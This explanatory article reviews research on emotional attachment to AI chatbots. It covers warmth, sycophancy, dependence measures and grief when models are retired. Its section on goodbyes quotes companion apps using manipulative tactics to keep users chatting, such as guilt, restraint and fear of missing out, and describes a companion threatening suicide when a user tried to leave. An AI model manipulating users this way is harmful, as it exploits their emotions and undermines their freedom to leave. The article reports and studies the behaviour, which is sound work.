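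The vector that made the chatbot warmer also made it more sycophantic. In tests over a slightly wider range of doses, sycophantic answers rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. People with a warm chatbot probably also had a more agreeable one, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreeableness.

### The goodbye test

Kirk and colleagues also wanted a measure based on what people did, rather than what they said about their feelings. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. 44% said goodbye, although it took extra time and their pay was fixed. Their average separation distress was 65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 among those who left without a goodbye.

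Many people say "please" and "thank you" to machines, so a goodbye may just be polite. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session. If 44% said goodbye after a month, then roughly 28% would have done so after a single session. Politeness or curiosity could therefore explain much of the 44%, and the remaining difference comes from the comparison that was not randomised.

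Goodbyes were also no more common overall with warm chatbots than with cold ones, because people said goodbye to the coldest version at a high rate too. But nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

### What a "number needed to harm" of 23 means

An average can hide a minority who react strongly, so Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible early sign of dependency.

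They then calculated a "number needed to harm", a figure epidemiologists use for how many people must meet a risk before one more of them is affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 21% of people with a cold chatbot showed the pattern, compared with about 25% of those with a warm one. In a group of 23, that is roughly five people with cold chatbots and six with warm ones.

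There was also one extra case for every 23 people who discussed emotional topics rather than political ones. When Kirk and colleagues compared people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics with people who had neither, they found one extra case for every 11 people, a difference of about 9 percentage points. In a group of 11, that is roughly three people instead of two.

"Harm" is a misleading word here because it refers to a pattern of ratings, not an injury. Kirk and colleagues classified people by the direction of their trends, so a small rise in sadness combined with a small dip in enjoyment was enough. Everyone in the calculation also used a chatbot, so the figure of 23 estimates what warmth adds, not how many people would become dependent if they took up a chatbot for the first time.

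### Memory, reliance and wellbeing

Participants clearly noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but memory mostly had no effect on their attachment to it and had none on their wellbeing. Memory moved people's view of the chatbot from "tool" towards "friend" by 3 points out of 100, while warmth moved it by 14. Part of the reason may be that a warm manner makes a chatbot seem to remember. Among people whose chatbot had no access to earlier chats, those with warm versions rated them 13 points higher for remembering than the others did.

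The topic of conversation had a larger effect on reliance than warmth did. People who discussed their emotional lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy, and the gap widened from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. One of the two questions measuring reliance asked whether people had used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice. Someone discussing a marriage gets more advice to act on than someone debating rail fares, which may explain the initial gap but explains less well why it grew.

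This extra reliance brought no measurable improvement in health. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. Warm and cold chatbots had indistinguishable effects, and the trial was large enough to rule out an average difference in emotional health of more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation. People who talked about emotional topics finished 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who talked about politics, a difference that an individual would be unlikely to notice.

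People who had emotional conversations were no worse off than the single-session group, while people who had political conversations were better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who talked to the chatbot about their feelings missed a chance to do something more useful but were not directly harmed. That interpretation relies on comparing two groups to which people were not randomly assigned.

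People felt better just after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, though this difference shrank over the month. A brief improvement is still a benefit. If the bereaved man gets to sleep at two instead of four, he would notice the difference, even though a wellbeing questionnaire at the end of the month may not show it.

### Heavier users do worse, but they chose to use it more

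In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed the 28-day ChatGPT trial in which personal conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI as a listener. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. An early version of the paper reported several small differences between these groups, including somewhat less dependence with the voice versions. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but it still links more time spent using the chatbot to greater loneliness, less socialising, and more emotional dependence and problematic use.

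Participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes a day. Most added very little. The average was 5.3 minutes, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28. Fang and colleagues accounted for participants' initial loneliness, but someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might well have talked more and become lonelier because of it. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show how they would have fared without it.

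People can increasingly prefer AI for emotional support without becoming more dependent on it. Shi and Fang (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, suggest that a good experience changes what people believe AI can do for them, and that this new belief guides where they turn next. Patients go back to a good doctor for the same reason. The preference becomes dependence if the belief is wrong.

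A slow decline is easier to detect in a longer study. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected did go on to use chatbots more.

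In the proposed vicious circle, loneliness leads people to use chatbots, and using chatbots makes them lonelier. The evidence for the second step comes from one survey question. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. Their evidence that disconnected people turn to chatbots is more convincing, partly because it came from the better measure.

That tendency complicates almost every study of existing users. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes an analysis of Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 Replika users, from a year before to a year after they first mentioned the app. After that first mention, their posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of similar Reddit users. The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users, who often said they had started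 during a period of loneliness or grief, or when a relationship was breaking down. Matching people on their earlier posts cannot fully account for such circumstances. The man in our example would have posted nothing unusual until his wife fell ill, and his posts would then have grown darker with or without an app.

People with few social ties have the most reason to seek emotional support from companion chatbots, and they may also be at greater risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who sought such support.

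### When agreement makes friends seem like hard work

A chatbot could crowd out other support without taking up much time, if it changed how people felt about their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) investigates this in five experiments on sycophancy, defined as actively affirming a user's views and reasoning.

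In the longest study, 1,364 US adults spent three weeks in one of four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the fourth had no AI conversations. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because easy agreement could do the most damage in those cases.

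Participants with the sycophantic chatbot ended up nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people. The drop in satisfaction was statistically associated with a narrowing gap between how well they felt understood by the chatbot and by people. All this happened even though the chatbot kept no memory between conversations.

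A shorter experiment suggests how crowding out might begin. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. Both effects were small, but if the man has told his assistant the hospital story at midnight, he may feel less need to tell his daughter on Sunday, and she loses the chance to hear how he is coping.

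Ibrahim and colleagues tracked social satisfaction in weekly surveys, but the group with no AI conversations completed only the first and last surveys. So we know that sycophantic AI left people less satisfied than neutral AI did, but not whether either left them less satisfied than no AI at all. The three kinds of chatbot did not differ in their effect on emotional wellbeing.

The effects were no stronger among people with weaker social networks, which seems at odds with the Stanford result. One possible explanation is that isolated people who seek out a companion chatbot differ from those whom researchers pay to use one.

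### How many people show signs of dependence

OpenAI has published the only estimate that covers a very large user base. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appear among roughly 0.15% of its weekly users and in 0.03% of messages. The company is concerned with signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week but does not update the rate. If the rate has not changed, it now corresponds to about 1.35 million people a week.

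Most of those 900 million people never use ChatGPT for comfort. If one in ten does, and nearly all the attached users are among them, the rate within that group would be about 1.5%. OpenAI warns that its detection has some false positives and that the estimate could change significantly as its methods improve. The estimate could also be too low, since a user can be very attached without writing anything that reveals it.

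Nguyen and colleagues report a far higher number because they count something different. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, and overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive or weakens a person's own judgement. They use a separate term, relational harm, for harm a person suffers within or because of the relationship. For example, a user who can't stop chatting is overreliant, but has suffered relational harm only if something bad follows, such as losing touch with friends.

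The researchers applied this taxonomy to 114 conversation histories from 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out pure role-play. At least one of 14 overreliance behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Signs of harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations. Harm often occurred alongside recurring patterns of overreliance, though overreliance did not always lead to harm. A transcript only records harm that the user mentions or that takes place in the chat, so the true share may be higher.

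| Source | Who | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All weekly ChatGPT users | Signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% of users |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults in a four-week trial | Wanting the chatbot more while liking it less | 23.0% of participants |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Adults who donated companion chats | At least one overreliance behaviour | 63.2% of conversations |
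| Fang and colleagues | Adults in a 28-day trial | Distress at separation and a felt need for the chatbot, from 1 to 5 | Average of 1.45 after one week |

The figures vary widely, mainly because the studies define dependence differently and cover different people. A company could quote the first row to make the problem look small, and a campaigner could quote the third to make it look large, without either misreporting the research.

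### Whether "dependence" is the right word

Kirk and colleagues use the language of addiction but point out where the comparison fails. A larger dose of a drug usually deepens dependence, whereas their warmest chatbot put people off. Severe addiction also involves pursuing something despite serious damage, and they found no such damage on average. They think it is more accurate to say that chatbot use displaces activities that would do a person more good.

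The trials so far offer little direct evidence that chatbots displace contact with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues found no fall in time spent with others, and Kirk and colleagues found no effect of warmth on loneliness or social connection. Heavier users socialised less only in Fang and colleagues' trial, but they had chosen to talk to the chatbot more, so the extra use may not have caused the difference. The trials also lasted only three or four weeks, and people who lose touch with a friend may not notice the loss for months.

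Growing sadness at parting does not prove that anything is wrong, since in a good marriage attachment deepens even as the early excitement fades. Kirk and colleagues reply that a deepening relationship should also bring more understanding, and that their participants felt less understood over the weeks. This is a fair argument against calling the bond a friendship, but it is weaker evidence of dependence, because people also keep up mildly disappointing habits, such as watching a series that has got worse, without anyone worrying about them.

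Some people do seem dependent on chatbots. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other for people who consider themselves addicted to chatbots. Difficulty controlling use was the most common concern, covering about 39% of the posts they sorted into themes. Many of those posts were about relapse and recovery. One user described being addicted for about a year, until a reply from the chatbot left them feeling ashamed. People go to these forums because they have a problem, so the posts can't show how common dependence is. But they do describe failed attempts to stop, which a four-week trial of ten-minute chats would be unlikely to produce.

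Most people in the trials therefore developed what is better called a mild attachment. The term "dependence" is better kept for people who keep using a chatbot after it has stopped comforting them, or who have lost other support while using it. We have learned least about these people from trials. Kirk, Fang and Ibrahim and their colleagues all recruited from the general population, and more than 70% of Fang and colleagues' participants had never used a companion app. Ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers assign lonely people to four hours of chatting a night. Researchers can more easily ask people who already use AI to give it up for a while, as one experiment has done.

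## What happens when a user says goodbye?

Giving up a chatbot for weeks takes resolve, but a user should be able to end a single session with a few words. Many users do say goodbye instead of just closing the app.

Between people, ending a conversation takes cooperation. In a 1973 study of telephone calls, the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks showed that callers seldom just stop. One offers to finish ("well, anyway"), the other accepts or brings up something new, and they say goodbye only after that. Hanging up before the other person answers seems rude, so the person leaving waits for a reply, which can keep them in the conversation. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), that a goodbye is "a voluntary signal that you’re about to leave the app". A company that earns money from engagement has an obvious reason to act on that signal.

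De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched three sets of conversations for 60 parting expressions, such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5% with Flourish, a wellness companion, and 11.8% with a companion used in a week-long loneliness experiment. In very long conversations, the share rose above half. The researchers conclude that more involved users are more likely to say goodbye. But they searched whole conversations, and a longer one has more chances to contain a match, which may explain part of the rise.

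### How companion apps reply

The same researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user on six popular companion apps. It chatted casually for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times per app, and two of them read all 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
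|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts it | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back | "No, you're not going" | 13% |
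| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not sent it | A further remark on the earlier subject | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. These five apps average 37.4%, the figure press reports usually give. Flourish, the sixth app, used none in 200 replies, and including it would lower the average to about 31%.

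Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. It was also the only one of the six that sold no premium add-ons at the time. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay. But Flourish is only one product and differs from the others in several ways, so the comparison can't show which difference explains its result.

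The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so a user can encounter them without a long history with a chatbot. Because the audit tested only these short conversations, it doesn't show what the apps send to people who have used them every day for years.

### Why people stay

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics in three online experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. The researchers then told them to send a goodbye message. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit (the researchers left out the tactic of ignoring the goodbye). People could then end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes.

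In the last experiment, another 1,137 people only read a goodbye and a reply supposedly from an app called Companiona. They rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
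| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer. The researchers' headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages people sent after Jessie hinted at having one more thing to say. The increase is so large because people who got a neutral farewell hardly ever wrote again. The same tactic kept people in the chat for less than a minute and a half longer.

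Many people spent that time trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which someone had written again, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were going. In 43%, the person replied politely. One participant, whose chatbot had said it feared being left alone, reassured it: "You have been more than enough". Another, whose chatbot had described grabbing them by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening. Others were less patient, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?"

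The researchers also asked people how they felt just after Jessie's reply, and used a statistical model to see which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Under every tactic, angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words but didn't stay longer, which is consistent with sending a quick retort and leaving. Curiosity explained why people stayed to hear Jessie's "one more thing". Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

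The second experiment gives firmer evidence about curiosity. It tested only the hint of something unsaid, on 1,160 people who had chatted for either five or 15 minutes. The hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left expected enjoyment unchanged. The hint worked as well after the shorter chat as after the longer one.

These results don't show how much of the effect comes from emotional pressure. The neutral farewell closed the conversation, while every tactic left it open. No group received an ordinary question, such as whether Jessie should remember something for next time, and people might have answered that too. Participants were also leaving because the researchers had told them to. Someone who has to get up for work has a better reason to ignore the reply, though someone fond of the chatbot may find it harder to ignore.

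For a company, the tactics carry different risks. Restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond made people much more inclined to quit and to warn others about the app, but premature exit and fear of missing out did not. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing when an app manipulates them through fear of missing out. People did a little better than that in his own data, where readers rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Even so, fear of missing out didn't turn them against the company. It also kept people longest, so a company that wants longer sessions has little reason to give it up. Suspicion offers users some protection, since people are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity when they think the chatbot's reply is meant to manipulate them, according to a summary of the research in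 the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026).

### When the chatbot acts hurt

Guilt may have played no part with Jessie because people had known her for only 15 minutes. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas explains why it could matter more in a longer relationship. People have a caregiving system as well as an attachment system, and it leads them to comfort others who seem upset. If a chatbot acts hurt when the user tries to go, leaving means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need them. De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture".

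People can respond this way without believing that a machine has feelings. Karpas recalls the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy whose on-screen digital creature died if its owner neglected it. Owners knew it wasn't alive and looked after it anyway. The sociologist Sherry Turkle concluded that such objects push "evolutionary buttons", because people are built to respond to anything that seems to need care.

Companion users describe much the same pull. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults, and most of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it, and she kept swearing she did. A student told his companion he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved,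 and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Another woman had decided to delete her companion after an exam, but its farewell "made me second-guess everything". In the most serious case, a companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to break up with it. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her so much that she was afraid to try another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker recruited some of their participants from people who had posted about their AI relationships online, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common such guilt is. They do show that it can occur in relationships that have lasted for months, which the experiments with Jessie could not test.

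De Freitas predicts that feeling responsible for a chatbot draws people away from others, and that a show of hurt works better on more attached users. Nobody has tested either prediction yet. The comparison of five-minute and 15-minute chats is weak evidence about attachment, because it used a tactic that relies on curiosity rather than care, and ten extra minutes create little attachment. He also suspects that some groups are more vulnerable, including teenagers and older people who have lost the family members or pets they used to look after. If he is right, the bereaved man would find it very hard to leave a chatbot that acted hurt, because he has just lost the person he cared for most.

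### Designed, learned or copied

A company could instruct its chatbot to discourage people from leaving. The motive is clear, and Flourish's result fits this explanation, but none of the studies here includes such an instruction. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know how the behaviour arises or whether designers are aware of how common it is.

A chatbot could also learn these tactics without anyone scripting them. If a company trains its model to prefer replies that keep people talking, clingy farewells may score well. In 2023, researchers at Chai described a system that selected replies likely to keep users engaged, and reported that it lengthened conversations by up to 70%. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps in the audit, so this kind of training doesn't inevitably produce them.

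Fiction is another plausible source. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including romances in which lovers beg each other to stay. The restraint replies look like online role-play, where writers put physical actions between asterisks. The companion that threatened suicide was one that another user had based on a character in a book. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing Games with My Heart* that the companion app Linky has a category for "yandere" characters, a type from Japanese fiction whose love turns obsessive and sometimes violent. Users who pick one have, in a sense, chosen a companion that makes leaving difficult.

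General-purpose models also tend to encourage companionship, even without instructions from a companion company. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) tested four models with the 368 prompts in their benchmark, *INTIMA*, and found that replies encouraging companionship were much more common than replies maintaining boundaries. This is only indirect evidence about farewells, because the benchmark covers emotional conversations in general.

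These explanations can all be true at once. For example, the auditors chose at random from popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. If users spend more time with clingy characters and an app promotes whatever people use most, possessive farewells will spread without the company asking for them.

Researchers could separate the causes by sending the same goodbyes to one model without a persona, with a fictional persona, with the company's instructions, and before and after training on engagement data. If the behavior became much more common under one of these conditions, that would point to the cause. Outsiders can run the first two tests on any open-weight model. The others require a company's cooperation, or a court order for its instructions and test results.

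Where the replies came from matters for deciding what to fix and whom to blame, but it matters less for deciding whether something is wrong. Rauh and colleagues use a common definition of a "dark pattern" as an interface that benefits its designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. A company that reads the audit and leaves the replies unchanged has also chosen to keep them, wherever they came from.

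### Have the apps changed?

In October 2025, after the audit, a Replika spokesperson told WIRED that the company's companion lets users log off easily and encourages them to take breaks. Character.AI said it had not reviewed the study. Some lawmakers have since moved to ban such tactics.

Rauh and colleagues tested five companion apps in November 2025, of which only Replika had been in the earlier audit. They told each chatbot they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Replika asked what was making them want to cancel "our chats", and Linky asked, "Why would you do that?" Nomi begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. HiWaifu's reply was slightly reproachful but described the character walking away. Paradot sent a picture of its character with a blank expression and no text.

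These are single replies, and announcing that you are leaving for good is more provocative than saying good night. The replies show that some apps still resisted departures in late 2025, but not whether the apps did so more or less often than before. Measuring that would require repeating the original test, with 200 goodbyes per app. De Freitas was still presenting the original findings in August 2026.

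### A neutral good night

The bereaved man has been describing the hospital when, at 1:40 a.m., he types that he should try to sleep. A chatbot using the tactics might reply that he is leaving very early and hasn't yet said what the doctor told him. That would combine a complaint about leaving too soon with a reminder that his story is unfinished, and it would send him back to the memory just as he was trying to stop thinking about it.

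In a neutral farewell, the chatbot answers the goodbye and then stops. De Freitas and colleagues used "Goodbye and take care", followed by a wish for a peaceful day, in one experiment and "Okay. That's all for now" in another. For the man, "Good night. I hope you get some sleep" would do. It doesn't ask him a question, raise a new subject or suggest that the chatbot will be lonely without him. The farewell should probably still be kind, because saying goodbye to the coldest chatbot in the four-week trial left some people with a lower opinion of it.

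Some friendly farewells still put slight pressure on the user to return. One companion in Chen and Hiniker's study told a student to enjoy his day at school and said it wanted to hear about it that night. Many people would like that message, but it also invites another session, and a user who receives one like it might prefer to spend the next evening on the phone to his daughter.

If the chatbot is going to suggest a calming exercise, it should do so before the user says good night, because afterwards even a helpful offer gives them a reason to stay. If the user's last message suggests that they might harm themselves, however, the chatbot should ask directly whether they are safe, even though the question will keep them in the chat.

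## What happens when a chatbot is changed, shut down or given up?

A company can change its chatbot's model, remove a feature or close the service without asking users, even though someone who types "good night" to the chatbot expects to find it again the next evening. A discontinuation is any event that ends or substantially disrupts a user's existing bond with a chatbot. Users can also cause one by deciding to stop.

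### What users lost, and how much warning they had

| Service | What happened | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | The company removed erotic role-play in February 2023 | None |
| Soulmate | The company closed this companion app at the end of September 2023 | About a week |
| Moxie | The maker of this robot for children ran out of money in December 2024 and said the robot would soon stop working | No fixed date |
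| Woebot | The company closed this mental health chatbot on 30 June 2025 | Several weeks |
| GPT-4o, first removal | OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 | Publicity for GPT-5, but no transition period |
| GPT-4o, retirement | OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 | About two weeks |
| Doubao | ByteDance shut down the custom characters in this Chinese chatbot on 15 July 2026 | 11 days |

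Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". Users did not know why their companions had changed or how long the change would last, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later, the company let people who had signed up before February return to their earlier companion.

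Soulmate's users had no such option. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 of them open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a death, some metaphorically and others literally. One user, whom Scientific American calls Mike, felt he was losing the love of his life. Many users planned for the end with their companion, and most saved its persona so they could recreate it on another platform.

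The Moxie robot cost about $800 and relied on an online language model, so it could not hold a conversation without its maker's servers. When a funding round fell through, the company gave parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown to their children. It later released software that let technically minded owners run the robot from their own computers. Woebot mostly used replies its staff had written in advance, so strictly speaking it was not a companion chatbot. Its founder blamed the closure on the cost and difficulty of satisfying US regulators. The evidence on how users of either product reacted is mostly anecdotal.

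GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. After protests, the company brought GPT-4o back within days as an option for paying users. In September 2025, however, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. People paying for GPT-4o could therefore still lose it during those conversations.

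Doubao's users had made characters based on celebrities, video game heroes, former partners and dead relatives. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that users could export their chat histories until 15 October, when ByteDance planned to delete them. ByteDance also offered to move characters to a sister app, Maoxiang. Alibaba closed the equivalent feature in its Qwen chatbot on the same day, without a grace period. Other companies have cut off particular groups of users, as Character.AI did when it barred minors from open-ended chats in late 2025.

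Several of these changes were meant to protect people. Italy's regulator was worried about children, and the Chinese shutdowns coincided with new rules against services that encourage emotional dependence. OpenAI presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Measures meant to reduce dependence can therefore cause the loss that dependent users fear most.

### How forum posts changed after two updates

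De Freitas and his colleagues treated the Replika and GPT-5 updates as natural experiments, events they had not arranged but could study by comparing Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each one. Their paper, *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026), covers 54,861 posts from forums about Replika and ChatGPT. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Users on both sets of forums wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

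The 2024 working paper gives more detail about Replika, based on a smaller set of 12,793 posts. People wrote about 23 negative posts a day before the update and about 141 a day afterwards. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60 a day, but in many of these people joked about the companions' odd behaviour, described ways round the filter or remembered the old version fondly. The share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level for almost a month.

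To check whether the update was responsible, De Freitas and colleagues looked at the same weeks of 2022 and at the period around a different Replika update in June 2023. Negativity did not rise in either. They also read 100 of the posts their software had labelled as sad. Sixty-five explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the companion, and 40 said the companion was lost altogether.

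So the update very probably caused the outcry. It is harder to say how much sadder it made people, because the number of posts quadrupled, from 93 to 374 a day. Upset people had more reason to post, and to post repeatedly, than people who were content with their companion, so part of the rise in negativity may reflect a change in who was writing.

The review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of users soon after the update. Those who felt that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health. But people who are already low may be quicker to feel that a companion has changed.

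### Mourning or disappointment

Posts containing the word "refund" went from 3 before the Replika update to 321 after it, but anyone might be annoyed to lose a feature they had paid for. To find out whether losing a companion is different from losing any other product, De Freitas and colleagues ran the survey in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than anything else they were asked about except a pet.

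The 120 respondents rated their expected disappointment and mourning on scales from 0 to 100. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose the companion as to lose their favourite app (both averaged 75). Mourning set the companion apart, averaging 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The researchers measured mourning by agreement with two statements, "I would mourn the loss" and "Life would have less meaning for me".

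The respondents were unusually committed to their companions. Replika's chief executive helped the researchers post the survey on the app's official forums, and 49% of respondents regarded their companion as a romantic partner. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have also found that people tend to overestimate how badly, and for how long, a loss will upset them. The ranking is probably more reliable than the scores, since people should overestimate their reaction to losing the pet and the car too.

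Some real losses have been as bad as those predictions. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate who had talked to a Doubao character for more than five hours a day and credited it with pulling her out of self-doubt. She said the platform's decision had ended their relationship. A researcher at Fudan University told the magazine that society does not recognise this kind of grief, and that users can recover only when someone does. Bereavement counsellors use the term "disenfranchised grief" for grief over a loss that other people don't treat as one. They first applied it to losses such as the death of an ex-partner or a pet, where the mourner may get no sympathy or time off work.

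### Why a better model can feel like a loss

De Freitas and colleagues attribute these reactions to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual. Earlier research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by moral character and personality, and less by memory. Relatives of people with dementia and similar diseases judge in much the same way. If this holds for chatbots, the bereaved man would be more upset if his assistant became brisk than if it forgot the name of Ruth's sister.

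In one experiment, 320 companion app users imagined that the company had just updated their app. Some read that nothing had changed, and others read that the companion had turned cold and was rejecting their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
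| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

*Average mourning, from 0 to 100.*

The option to go back reduced mourning, but people still mourned a changed companion much more than an unchanged one. The option also made people slightly more uneasy when nothing had changed, perhaps because they wondered why the company was offering it.

Another experiment, with 302 users, tested reactions to improvements in a companion. Mourning averaged 14 when the companion stayed the same, 21 when it became better at understanding language and emotion, and 40 when it became able to talk to thousands of people at once and was "deeply in love" with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that this last version was technically more capable, so a company that tests a new model only for ability would miss what upset them.

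In both experiments, people only imagined the updates, and a companion falling in love with 600 people is more unusual than most software updates. But the researchers assigned the updates at random, so the differences in mourning come from the updates people read about rather than from who chose to respond, which could affect the forum posts.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the best-documented case involving a general assistant. After OpenAI first removed the model, users campaigned on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read them all and found relational attachment in 27%, practical dependence in 13% and both in 6%. Well over half of the posts fitted none of their ten categories.

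Users in the first group often had a name for their chatbot, and some felt that it existed only in one model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another wished they could have said goodbye. People who depended on the model for work complained that they had spent a lot of time learning to get good results from it. They saw GPT-5 as a worse tool that had arrived without warning.

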